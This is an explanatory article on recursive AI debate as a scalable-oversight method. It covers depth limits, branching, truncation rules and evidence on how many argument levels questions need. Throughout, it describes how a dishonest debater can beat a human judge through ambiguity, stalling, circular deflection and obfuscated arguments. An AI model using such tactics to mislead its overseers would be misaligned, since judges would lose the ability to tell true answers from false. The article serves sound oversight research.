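# Depth Limits and Truncation Rules in Recursive AI Debate

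## What is a recursive debate, and why must its depth be limited?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. In a recursive debate, the debaters spend each new round on a single disputed subclaim from the previous one, until what remains is small enough for the judge to check. Some researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes that usage from the one meant here, in which the debaters address a judge who has to decide which answer is correct.

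Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks where people can no longer recognise a good answer. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether the backflip worked, and that judgment is enough to train on. Other answers contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong too, so they also need to be criticised. In *Writeup*, their account of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

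The hope behind debate is that a judge who cannot check a whole answer may be able to check one small disputed piece of it, and that an opponent who wants to win will look for the weakest piece. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program runs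 in production with a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge can look up the version quickly, without reading and understanding the program.

### The decomposition tree

The full argument for an answer forms a decomposition tree. The root is the claim in dispute. A debater supports it with subclaims, which can have subclaims of their own. The tree ends in leaves, which are claims simple enough for the judge to check directly. Each step from a claim to one of its subclaims is a level, and the number of subclaims a debater may offer for one claim is the branching.

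*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines such a tree by its depth *d* and its width *q*, the number of subclaims under each claim. Before the debate starts, everyone accepts a rule for computing the truth of a claim from the truth of its subclaims. The rule might require all of them to be true, or only a majority. The human judge answers one question per leaf, so checking every leaf takes *q*<sup>*d*</sup> questions. With four subclaims per claim, that is 1,024 questions at five levels and more than a million at ten.

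A debate follows a single path from the root of the tree to one leaf, and the judge answers the question at that leaf. Irving and colleagues argue that this path can be evidence about the whole tree because of how the debaters choose it. If a strong opponent could have attacked any branch, chose this one, and still lost, the unvisited branches are probably sound too. This inference is only as reliable as the opponent's ability to find a weak branch where one exists.

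### An example with prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a simple question about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater correctly answers that there are 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The dishonest debater must now support the 9 with claims about smaller ranges. These have to add up to 9, so at least one must be too high. In this example, the dishonest debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, and the honest debater answers that there are 4. The next round covers only the numbers up to 10. The dishonest debater again has to place the extra prime somewhere, and claims that there are 2 primes between 5 and 10. The honest debater says that there is 1.

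The judge needs to settle only this last claim, by checking that 7 is the only prime among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Earlier rounds may help the judge understand the claim, but whoever wins the final round wins the debate. This debate stops before reaching its depth limit because no objections are left to pursue.

The dishonest debater could try to defend the claim of 2 primes by exploiting the ambiguity of "between". If the range includes 5, then 5 and 7 both count and the claim is true. But the argument then counts 5 twice, because the range up to 5 also includes it, and the honest debater can attack the addition instead. To prevent the dishonest debater from switching between the two readings, the rules allow cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent to pin down details. The copy answers that the range means greater than 5 and at most 10. On that reading, the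 ranges meet without overlapping and the claim is false.

The 2018 paper has a more regular version of the same debate. One debater states how many primes are in a range and how many are in its lower half. The other says which half has the false count, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. Each halving is one level, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 levels and one of about a billion takes 30, but the judge checks only one number in either case.

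### Why honesty wins when there is no limit

Whether honesty is a winning strategy in such a game depends on which trees exist. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated the condition in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. (Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions and combining the answers.) For any question with a correct answer, there must be a tree in which a human can verify the answer at every leaf. At every point above the leaves, the human must also be able to verify the answer by assuming that the answers just below it are correct, and must never accept a wrong answer when those below are right. The debaters, rather than the human, have to find this tree, and Shah assumes they are powerful enough to do so.

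Suppose the honest debater goes first and the debate has no depth limit. The honest debater states the answer and the subanswers from the tree that support it. The opponent must dispute one of these or concede. If the opponent disputes one, the honest debater defends it in the same way, and the debate moves one level closer to a leaf. Because the tree is finite, eventually either the opponent concedes or the debate reaches a leaf, where the judge sees that the honest debater is right. Since honesty always wins, the first debater has nothing to gain by lying. Shah says that when the two debaters answer simultaneously, a similar argument gives honesty at least an even chance of winning, which is the most any strategy can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

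The proof depends heavily on the requirement that the opponent attack one of the honest debater's subclaims. Demski objected that a dishonest opponent would much prefer to argue for a different claim. Suppose the honest debater says that 2 + 2 is 4. The opponent says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the honest debater disputes 2 + 3, the opponent can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. (The sums stand in for claims that a judge cannot check.) Each step would be valid if the next claim were true, and the debate never reaches a leaf. Shah agreed that the 2019 rules allow this, since they let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, and suggested making the debaters explore both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the resources.

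The dishonest debater may also go first. A wrong answer must rest on at least one false subclaim or invalid step, so the honest opponent always has something to attack, but may not be able to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot tell which is false, even when both debaters know that one of them is. This is called an obfuscated argument, and extra depth does not help against it because the opponent does not know which subclaim to pursue.

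### What changes when the debate has to stop

A debate that never ends produces no verdict, so there is nothing to train on. Judges' time also costs money. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes human time as among the most expensive resources in practice. The OpenAI team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time while spending at most ten minutes on each debate.

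Shah pointed out that a debate limited to *N* levels needs a stronger assumption than an unlimited one. The unlimited debate assumes that each question has a finite tree, which can be of any size. The limited debate assumes that every question has a checkable tree of depth at most *N*. Shah said this stronger assumption is presumably false.

A depth limit that works for a small question can be too shallow for a larger one. Suppose the debaters count primes by repeatedly halving a range of numbers. Ten levels are enough for a range of 1,024. In a range of a million, ten levels leave them arguing about a stretch of roughly a thousand numbers. If one debater says it contains 78 primes and the other says 79, the judge has no quick way to tell who is right. A limit of 20 is enough for a million numbers but not for a billion. Dividing the question differently might give a shallower tree, but such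 a division may not exist for every question, and the judge may not be able to follow it.

The longest path in the tree matters more than the typical one, because an opponent who chooses where the debate goes next can steer it into the branch where the honest debater's supporting argument is deepest. The debate can then reach the depth limit before it reaches a leaf, and the honest debater is left with a true claim that they could have shown to be true with more levels.

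Two recent theoretical protocols avoid the difficulty by assuming that the debate ends on a claim the judge can evaluate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the debate runs for as many levels as the tree has, so it always reaches such a claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a final round *d* in which the judge says directly whether the current claim is true. The designer of a debate on open-ended questions in ordinary language does not know in advance what *d* should be, and it may well differ between questions.

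A practical format therefore has to fix a depth limit, the largest number of levels a debate may descend. It also has to fix the branching, because the two depend on each other. Splitting a range into quarters instead of halves reaches a single number out of a million in 10 levels instead of 20, but gives the debaters and the judge more subclaims to track at each level. Finally, the format needs a truncation rule. Truncation means ending a debate because its budget has run out before it reaches a leaf, and the rule determines the verdict or the scores in that case.

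### Levels and turns

A debate's depth is different from its length. A turn is one statement by one debater, and debaters can take many turns without going down a level. In early debates run by Barnes and colleagues, which had no fixed structure, debaters often repeated slightly different versions of the most compelling part of their argument instead of narrowing in on what they disagreed about. Under the team's later rules, a single level took several moves, since both sides made an argument, both raised objections, and each then decided which objections to accept.

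Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The last two turns go deeper into one line of argument. If Alice had instead responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, the debate would have been a turn longer but no deeper. An experiment that gives debaters six turns instead of two may therefore not increase the depth of recursion.

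The amount the judge reads is different from both the depth of the debate and the length of the transcript. In one protocol from the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first debater writes out the value of every gate in a circuit, a network of simple logical operations, and the second points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the transcript has more than a million entries, but the judge reads only 23 bits of it: 20 to learn which gate is in dispute, one for the gate's output and two for its inputs. The dispute narrows only once, from the whole circuit to a single gate. But in another of their protocols, the debaters move down the circuit gate by gate, and the judge reads one more bit for each extra level.

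## What limits have debate formats set on depth, branching and length?

The debates that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 consist of a limited number of short statements. Anyone running one has to decide how short the statements should be and how many to allow. The OpenAI team worked on these choices in 2019, with people playing the debaters.

### Why OpenAI gave up free text

Barnes and colleagues began with free-text debates in which debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters, or roughly 60 words. They eventually used short physics puzzles as questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team originally planned to show the transcripts to workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare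 their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer.

The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it, and judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest side stalled by asking what that meant and adding a question of its own. The format did not force the debate to narrow, so further statements gave the dishonest side more chances to change the subject.

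The team decided to look for a clear advantage for honesty rather than small statistical gains, so it set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes. Measuring this was also quicker than comparing against baselines, which let the team revise the rules faster.

### The 2019 rules, step by step

Under the rules that the team favoured by the end of 2019, each round is about one claim and one objection to it. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. A round goes as follows:

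1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument with two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can be at most 250 characters long.
2. Both debaters simultaneously object to the other's argument. They can attack individual claims or the structure of the argument, and can raise as many objections as fit into 250 characters.
3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
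4. One challenged objection, with the claim it attacks, becomes the topic of a new round. The depth limit goes down by one.
5. If there are no challenged objections, or the depth limit is zero, the judge decides who won the current round. That debater wins the whole debate.

Both sides build an argument and attack because the team had noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a misleading argument than when they could present an argument of their own. Simultaneous moves were meant to remove any advantage from going first or last.

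The rules give no number for the depth limit. If it is 3, the debate can have four rounds, which start with depth limits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The two debaters each write up to 500 characters per round, so the judge reads about 4,000 characters in total. If a debater supports every claim with four others, there are 4 claims at the first level, 16 at the second and 64 at the third, and the last round is about only one of those 64. The opponent's claims are also open to attack, so each round can have eight targets, and the last round could be about any one of 512 claims.

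Four thousand characters are roughly 700 words, which take about three minutes to read. At that speed, reading alone would fill the judge's ten minutes only after about 14 rounds. But the judge also needs time to think, and may need the earlier rounds to understand the last one.

### Tight limits make arguments ambiguous

An argument with four supporting claims has about 50 characters for each of them and for the claim they support. That is plenty for "there are 2 primes between 5 and 10", but often too little for a claim about physics.

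Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases, which it does not. The dishonest debater could say that the term included the air when the honest debater disputed the spill, and that it meant only the ice when the honest debater disputed the increase in displacement. Explaining this trick to the judge takes more space than using it. The judge cannot rule against anyone who is ambiguous, since the honest debater will inevitably be ambiguous too.

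Recursion can make the problem worse, because each new round separates a claim from the argument around it. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a very long computation whose memory is too large to describe to the judge. The dishonest debater describes the memory at the start, midpoint and end, and the honest debater must challenge whichever half contains an error. In the first round, asking about a single bit of the memory at the midpoint is enough to tell which half to challenge. Two moves later, the debaters may be arguing about a stretch in the middle of the computation, with only vague descriptions of its start, midpoint and end. Each description can fit a huge number of memory states, and no practical number of questions will reveal which half is wrong.

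The team's remedy was cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent, with each question and answer limited to 200 characters. The debater can ask around ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether the displacement includes the air. If the answer is no, they can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it is yes, they can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

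The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes it. But a quoted question and answer can be 400 characters long, compared with 250 for the argument they replace. Shorter limits therefore save the judge less time than the character counts suggest, because debaters must use some of the text to explain what they meant.

Human debaters cannot be copied, but they can go back to an earlier round and replay the debate whenever someone seems to have changed their meaning. This is quick if both players act in good faith, but could in principle take exponentially long.

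### Making debaters pay for depth

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described a revised format in which debaters answered subquestions and could propose better answers to each other's subquestions. Each round also included a question about which main answer the subanswers supported. This gave the honest debater something to challenge when every subanswer was true but together they were misleading.

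The team had also found a way for a debate to waste all its levels. If one debater is picked at random to choose the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they are picked, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can understand. Under the new rules, a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one debater is willing to accept this penalty, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. The penalty discourages pointless levels without requiring the designer to know in advance how many a question needs.

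### Formal protocols

Theoretical papers usually leave the depth and branching as variables, *d* and *q*, and count computation steps and questions to the judge instead of characters and minutes. This allows much wider trees than the 2019 rules. Li and colleagues give an example with 99 subclaims. Each subclaim is that a particular published paper is correct and supports a conclusion. The first debater states which of the 99 are true, and the second picks one at random, using probabilities calculated from the rule that combines the subclaims. The judge does not have to read the list, but the debaters may have to repeat the debate many times to be confident of catching a lie.

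Brown-Cohen and colleagues need narrower trees for their prover-estimator debate, in which one debater offers subclaims and the other estimates how likely they are to be true. With *q* subclaims, the estimator has to assign a probability to each of the 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of true and false. The bound on its computation includes the factor *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 128 for two subclaims, 16,384 for four and about 10 billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore usually keep *q* constant regardless of the size of the problem. Repeated halving, as in the example of the primes, keeps *q* at 2.

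A formal debate can also be long without being deep if the dispute narrows only once, as in the circuit protocol. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses such a debate, in which the first debater goes through a computation and states the probability of each next bit. If the debate aborts at a disputed claim, the judge rules on that claim alone. If it never aborts, the first debater wins.

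### Formats for language models

Most recent debate experiments with language models use a fixed number of turns and no recursion. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model answers a programming or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer. They then give two rounds of speeches, without seeing each other's speech for the current round. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the speeches. In some earlier experiments, including those of Khan and colleagues in 2024, the judge could not see the passage that the question was about. The speeches therefore supplied evidence as well as arguments, so the number of turns alone does not measure how much help the judge received.

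*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) limits each debate turn in tokens (words or parts of words). Two models each get up to 192 tokens for an opening, 128 for a rebuttal and 64 for a closing statement. A moderator then gets 192 for the verdict, for a total of 960. To make the comparison fair, a single model answering alone and three models voting also get 960. The debates rarely needed the full amount. Rebuttals used about 85% of their allowance, while closing statements and verdicts used about 15%.

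In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment compared three formats, in which the judge sees an answer alone, an answer with a critique, or an answer with a critique and a rebuttal.

Some systems do build trees, but they review scientific papers and have no human judge. *Tree-of-Debate* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has two models argue on behalf of two papers. A moderator model splits the topic into *k* subtopics. It goes deeper, up to a maximum depth, where the arguments are progressing, a good question is unanswered or neither paper has clearly won. It then reads the whole tree and writes a comparison, so every additional branch gives it more to read.

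*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) looks for weaknesses that a paper's authors have not admitted. Five models with different specialties each start a tree of criticisms. An advocate for the paper answers each criticism, and the critic revises or withdraws it. A moderator can then add up to two more specific criticisms one level down, where the tree stops.

| Format | Depth | Branching | Length | What the judge or moderator sees |
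|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early free-text debates | No recursion | None | 350 characters per statement | The transcript |
| 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues | Fixed limit, reduced by 1 each round | 2 to 4 claims per argument | 250 characters per argument and 250 for objections | All rounds, but mainly the last |
| Li and colleagues | *d* levels | *q* subclaims | One path down the tree per run | One leaf per run |
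| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | *d* levels | *q* subclaims, with *q* constant | One path down the tree | The claim at the bottom |
| *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* | No recursion | None | Up to one claim per bit of the computation | The disputed claim |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No recursion | None | An answer and two rounds of speeches | The problem, answer and speeches |
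| *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* | No recursion | None | Three rounds and a verdict, 960 tokens in total | The debate |
| Arcadia Alignment | No recursion | None | One to three turns | The answer and any critique or rebuttal |
| *Tree-of-Debate*, Kargupta and colleagues | Moderator decides, up to a maximum | *k* subtopics | An argument, a response and a revision from each side per subtopic | The whole tree |
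| *Tree-of-Concerns* | 1 level | Up to 2 further criticisms | Four stages per criticism | Individual criticisms |

### Why the language-model formats are shallow

Arcadia Alignment limited its debates to three turns because of cost. To imitate the effect of training, the group generated many versions of each turn and favoured those that did best with the judge. For each question, it sampled 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500. A fourth turn with 20 versions of each reply would add a million calls, or about $9,500 at the same price per call. This increase comes from the sampling method, since a fourth turn in a single debate needs only one more call. The group says it is particularly interested in testing protocols that encourage debaters to split problems into simpler subclaims.

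*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also favours using fewer turns to reduce costs, since removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. However, the experiment did not test recursion.

*Tree-of-Concerns* tested the effect of adding a second level to its tree, using a benchmark of weaknesses that reviewers and later papers had pointed out. With one level, the system's top ten criticisms covered 36.1% of the listed weaknesses, and 40.3% of its criticisms matched one. A second level raised coverage to only 37.4% and cut the share of matching criticisms to 22.1%. The average number of added branches per paper rose from 5.2 to 14.8, as the models split already specific criticisms into narrow or overlapping ones.

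Some of that loss may come from the scoring. In a sample of 100 unmatched criticisms from the one-level system, 40 identified a real weakness in more detail than the benchmark did. Such narrow points lower the score of a system that is supposed to reproduce a reviewer's list. They could be useful in a recursive debate, where the judge needs a claim small enough to check.

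## How many levels do arguments in ordinary language need?

In a debate about primes, one can calculate the depth in advance by counting the halvings needed to reach a single number. No such formula exists for arguments about physics, films or policy, and none of the debate studies discussed so far measured how many levels a set of real questions needs. The closest evidence is two unfinished argument trees from the OpenAI team's physics debates. Researchers working on other problems have broken claims about film reviews, school science questions, whole novels and very long prompts into smaller pieces, and some recorded the depth, which was usually three levels or fewer. These trees are weak evidence that three levels would be enough for a debate, because some stopped at a cap set by their designers, and the rest covered easy questions or only cut a text into shorter texts.

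### The physics trees

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for several of their physics problems. Each node is a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the nodes below it are the subquestions a debater would use to support one of those answers. Most of the trees are dishonest arguments, but they included two incomplete honest ones for comparison. In their notes, they report around 30 nodes per tree, with less than half of the argument written out. For a problem called Three bergs, they report more than 20 nodes, with only one branch having reached a leaf.

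These node counts imply a minimum depth. If 30 nodes are less than half of a tree, the whole tree has more than 60. With two subquestions per question, a tree with four levels below the root has 31 nodes and one with five has 63, so at least five levels are needed. With four subquestions per question, three levels are enough, because that tree has 85 nodes. Both figures assume that all branches are equally long. In a lopsided tree some paths are longer, and the depth limit has to cover the longest one.

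Drawing more of the tree can also reveal a mistake higher up. In Three bergs, the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on the ninth node, because whoever wrote the argument had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. The honest debater would have to go back and rebuild that part to cover the iceberg's weight and the upward push from both the water and the air. In a real debate with a depth limit, the debater could not recover the levels already used on the first version.

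Even the bottom nodes were hard to judge. In this version of the rules, the debaters state probabilities, and whoever gave more probability to the judge's answer scores higher. A dishonest debater can cast doubt on a conclusion by adding a little doubt at every bottom node, so the largest disagreement at the bottom of the honest trees was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable".

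An example shows why the number is so high. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic score, if the claim is true, the honest debater gains only about 0.04 over the opponent, because the two probabilities are close. If it is false, the honest debater loses about 3.7, because the opponent gave that outcome a 4% chance, 40 times the honest debater's 0.1%. The honest debater therefore comes out ahead only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure the claim is true.

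A layperson who is 95% sure of a statement about buoyancy would normally say they had checked it, but here that judge would give the round to the wrong side. Many of the bottom nodes were therefore not leaves, and the honest debater would need more levels to reach claims that a layperson can be almost certain of. The two trees are also a tiny sample, and the people who drew them were looking for problems with debate, not estimating typical depth.

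### Trees that ended at a leaf

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a dataset of proof trees for 1,840 grade-school science questions, such as why astronauts need oxygen in their spacesuit backpacks. Three trained annotators wrote the trees. Each step had to make a single inference, and the informal goal was to include everything a young child would need to know to answer the question. Writing and reviewing a tree took about 20 minutes.

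The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the other half have three to 17. Two steps can be on the same level, so a tree can have fewer levels than steps. Most steps combine two facts into a conclusion. Three such steps make three levels if each one supports the next, but only two if the first two independently support the third. Seventeen such steps could make five levels or as many as 17. So for these questions, which children answer at school, a tree of about average size has two or three levels.

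Arguments about everyday situations seem to need slightly more steps. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023) compares EntailmentBank with a set of human-annotated trees about everyday scenarios. The everyday trees average 4.71 steps, about half a step more than the 4.26 it gives for EntailmentBank. The earlier paper's average for EntailmentBank was 3.2, so the two papers evidently count steps differently or count different trees.

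In both datasets, the annotators decided when an explanation was complete. One EntailmentBank tree relies on the fact that a mirror is a kind of reflective object, and no one asked the annotator to defend it. In a debate, the opponent can challenge any claim, and the honest debater has to support it or persuade the judge that it needs no support. These cooperative explanations are therefore probably shallower than the arguments the same claims would need against an opponent.

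The other trees that reached their leaves come from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI trained a language model to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13. It then combined the results, two to eight at a time, until there was one summary of the whole book. The trees usually had three levels and rarely four or more.

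The number of levels follows from the length of the book and how much text the model could read at once, which was 2,048 tokens. With groups of about ten, a book ten times as long needs only one more level. A model that could read the whole novel at once would need no levels.

Such a tree could be useful in a debate about a book, because someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down through the summaries to a passage that takes a few minutes to read. But a reader can misjudge a short passage without its context. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Every level also added errors. People rated the summaries of whole books significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and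 colleagues attribute to errors accumulating up the tree.

### Trees that ended at a cap

The research nonprofit Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each saw only one step of it. Someone who had read a film review by Roger Ebert made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. They supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second reader added quotes that pointed the other way. The judges, who had not read the review, then rated one step each. If they found any step unlikely to be valid, the claim counted as false.

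Ought allowed at most two levels, one from the claim to its subclaims and one from the subclaims to the quotes. The 49 trees it analysed have 4.2 steps on average, which means about three subclaims per claim. Without any argument, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With the best scoring settings for each depth, which Ought chose after the fact, accuracy was 55% with no levels, 65% with one and 69% with two. Ought says it cannot tell from these results whether accuracy differs significantly between one level and two.

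The mistakes suggest that two levels were often too few. Under one scoring setting, the judges rejected 12 true claims, six of them partly because the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a convincing small tree. One reviewer, for example, spent a paragraph on the petty humiliations a character suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favorable to the film, but no single sentence in it is. Ought proposed deeper trees for such cases and hoped that five-level trees would reliably settle a larger set of claims, but it had not tested them.

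More recent work gives language models a recursion limit and lets them decide how to use it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long prompt outside the model. The model writes programs to search the prompt, split it up and call other models on the pieces. With a maximum depth of 0, the model can write programs but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at depth 2 or 3 the models it calls can also write programs and call other models.

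A higher depth limit helped GPT-5 most on a task that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. Its score rose from 43.9 at depth 0 to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. On a simpler task, which required going through the list only once, its score rose from 36.0 to 56.0 at depth 1 and hardly rose after that. On questions about large code repositories, its score was highest at depth 2 and fell to its depth 0 level at depth 3.

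Extra depth often hurt a second model, Qwen3-Coder. Its score on the code questions fell steadily from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3, although it did much better with two levels than with one on questions that required combining several documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors, which the model often made in the programs it wrote. At greater depths, the models it called made them too.

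In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. A second level never raised the score and usually lowered it. On the list task, it lowered DeepSeek's score from 42.1% to 33.7% and Kimi's from 60.0% to 55.0%. Kimi scored 86.6% on that task without recursion. Finding one phrase in a long text took DeepSeek 3.6 seconds without recursion, 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two. In one failure at depth 2, the prompt asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, and the model answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

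These results are weaker evidence against deep recursion than the scores suggest. Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so a drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. Some of the lost points also come from formatting. DeepSeek scored 0% on the list task without recursion, but Wang's inspection of its responses showed that it had found the answers and written long explanations instead of using the required format. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may handle depth better.

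The recursion limits also show only how well a particular model does when it may use that many levels, not how many a problem needs. The models were looking for answers, with no opponent or human judge. Theoretical work suggests that no fixed limit is right for every problem size. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a constant depth gives a model no more power than managing a single context well, for instance by summarising as it goes. With the same space for each call, a model whose depth can grow with the problem can solve harder problems.

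| Decomposition | Depth | Branching | Who split the problem | Why the tree stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano | Not counted | Not stated | The researchers | Left unfinished, with few leaves reached |
| Science questions, Dalvi and colleagues | 3.2 steps on average, 17 at most | Usually 2 facts per step | Three trained annotators | A young child would need no further facts |
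| Novels, Wu and colleagues | Usually 3 levels | 10 to 13 at the lowest level, up to 8 above | A fixed program | The passages were short enough to summarise |
| Film reviews, Ought | 2 levels | About 3 subclaims | People who had read the review | A cap of 2 |
| Long prompts, Zhang and colleagues | At most 0, 1, 2 or 3 levels | Chosen by the model | The model | The cap, or the model's own choice |
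| Long prompts, Wang | At most 1 or 2 levels | Chosen by the model | The model | The cap, or the model's own choice |

### Depth depends on the judge

An argument can reach a leaf sooner for one judge than for another. Suppose the debate is about whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube melts. If the judge knows that a floating object displaces its own weight in water, one step is enough: the melted ice weighs the same as before, so it exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. For any other judge, the debater has to defend the principle first, which might take an argument about pressure and then one about balanced forces.

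Barnes and Christiano deliberately chose judges for whom the trees would be deep. Candidates had to answer all five questions correctly on a test of attention and critical reasoning, and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. They wanted to imitate a future in which AI systems know much more than the people judging them. The trees would therefore probably have been shallower for a physics student.

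A 2024 essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, formalizes this gap with a hierarchy of sources of answers that has human judgment at the bottom. Any question that one source can answer breaks down into steps that the source below it can answer. The depth of the debate is the number of levels between the AI system and the judge. If each answer takes 1,000 steps at the level below, three levels produce a billion steps that a human could judge. A debate that follows one disputed step per level needs only 3,000 steps, as long as the debaters can tell which step is wrong.

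On this account, a debate needs fewer levels when the judge knows more, and may need more levels when the AI system is more capable. The essay gives the example of a model that has learned very efficient shortcuts from its training data. Such a model might reach an answer in a few steps, but the same reasoning written in steps that humans can judge might be about as long as the entire training dataset. A depth limit that was more than enough for one generation of models could therefore be too low for the next, even with the same questions and judges.

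### Wide steps and good splits

Depth also depends on branching, as it did with the primes. Combining the 200 or so passages of a book takes three levels in groups of ten, but eight in pairs. Wider steps help only if the judge can still follow them.

Ought's judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases Ought partly blamed steps that were too complex. One false claim said that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The judges overlooked this gap, and the opposing side could not explain it because it could only quote from the review. Ought suggested making the individual steps simpler, which requires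 larger trees.

Two trees of the same depth can also differ in how well they divide the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with one level of recursion on long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. It solved 50.6% of them without hints about how to split them up and 65.6% with hints. In mathematics, it solved only 5.6% without hints, compared with 26.0% for the same model without recursion. Hints raised the recursive model's score to 32.0%. A debate that splits the problem poorly may use up its levels without getting closer to anything the judge can check.

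### Reasons that resist being split

Some knowledge may not break down into a usable argument tree at any depth. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are justified in being 90% confident about many more questions than they could defend to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert thinks in concepts that a layperson lacks, and often trusts those concepts because of experience. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messy and another clean. That feeling can be reliable even without subclaims to support it.

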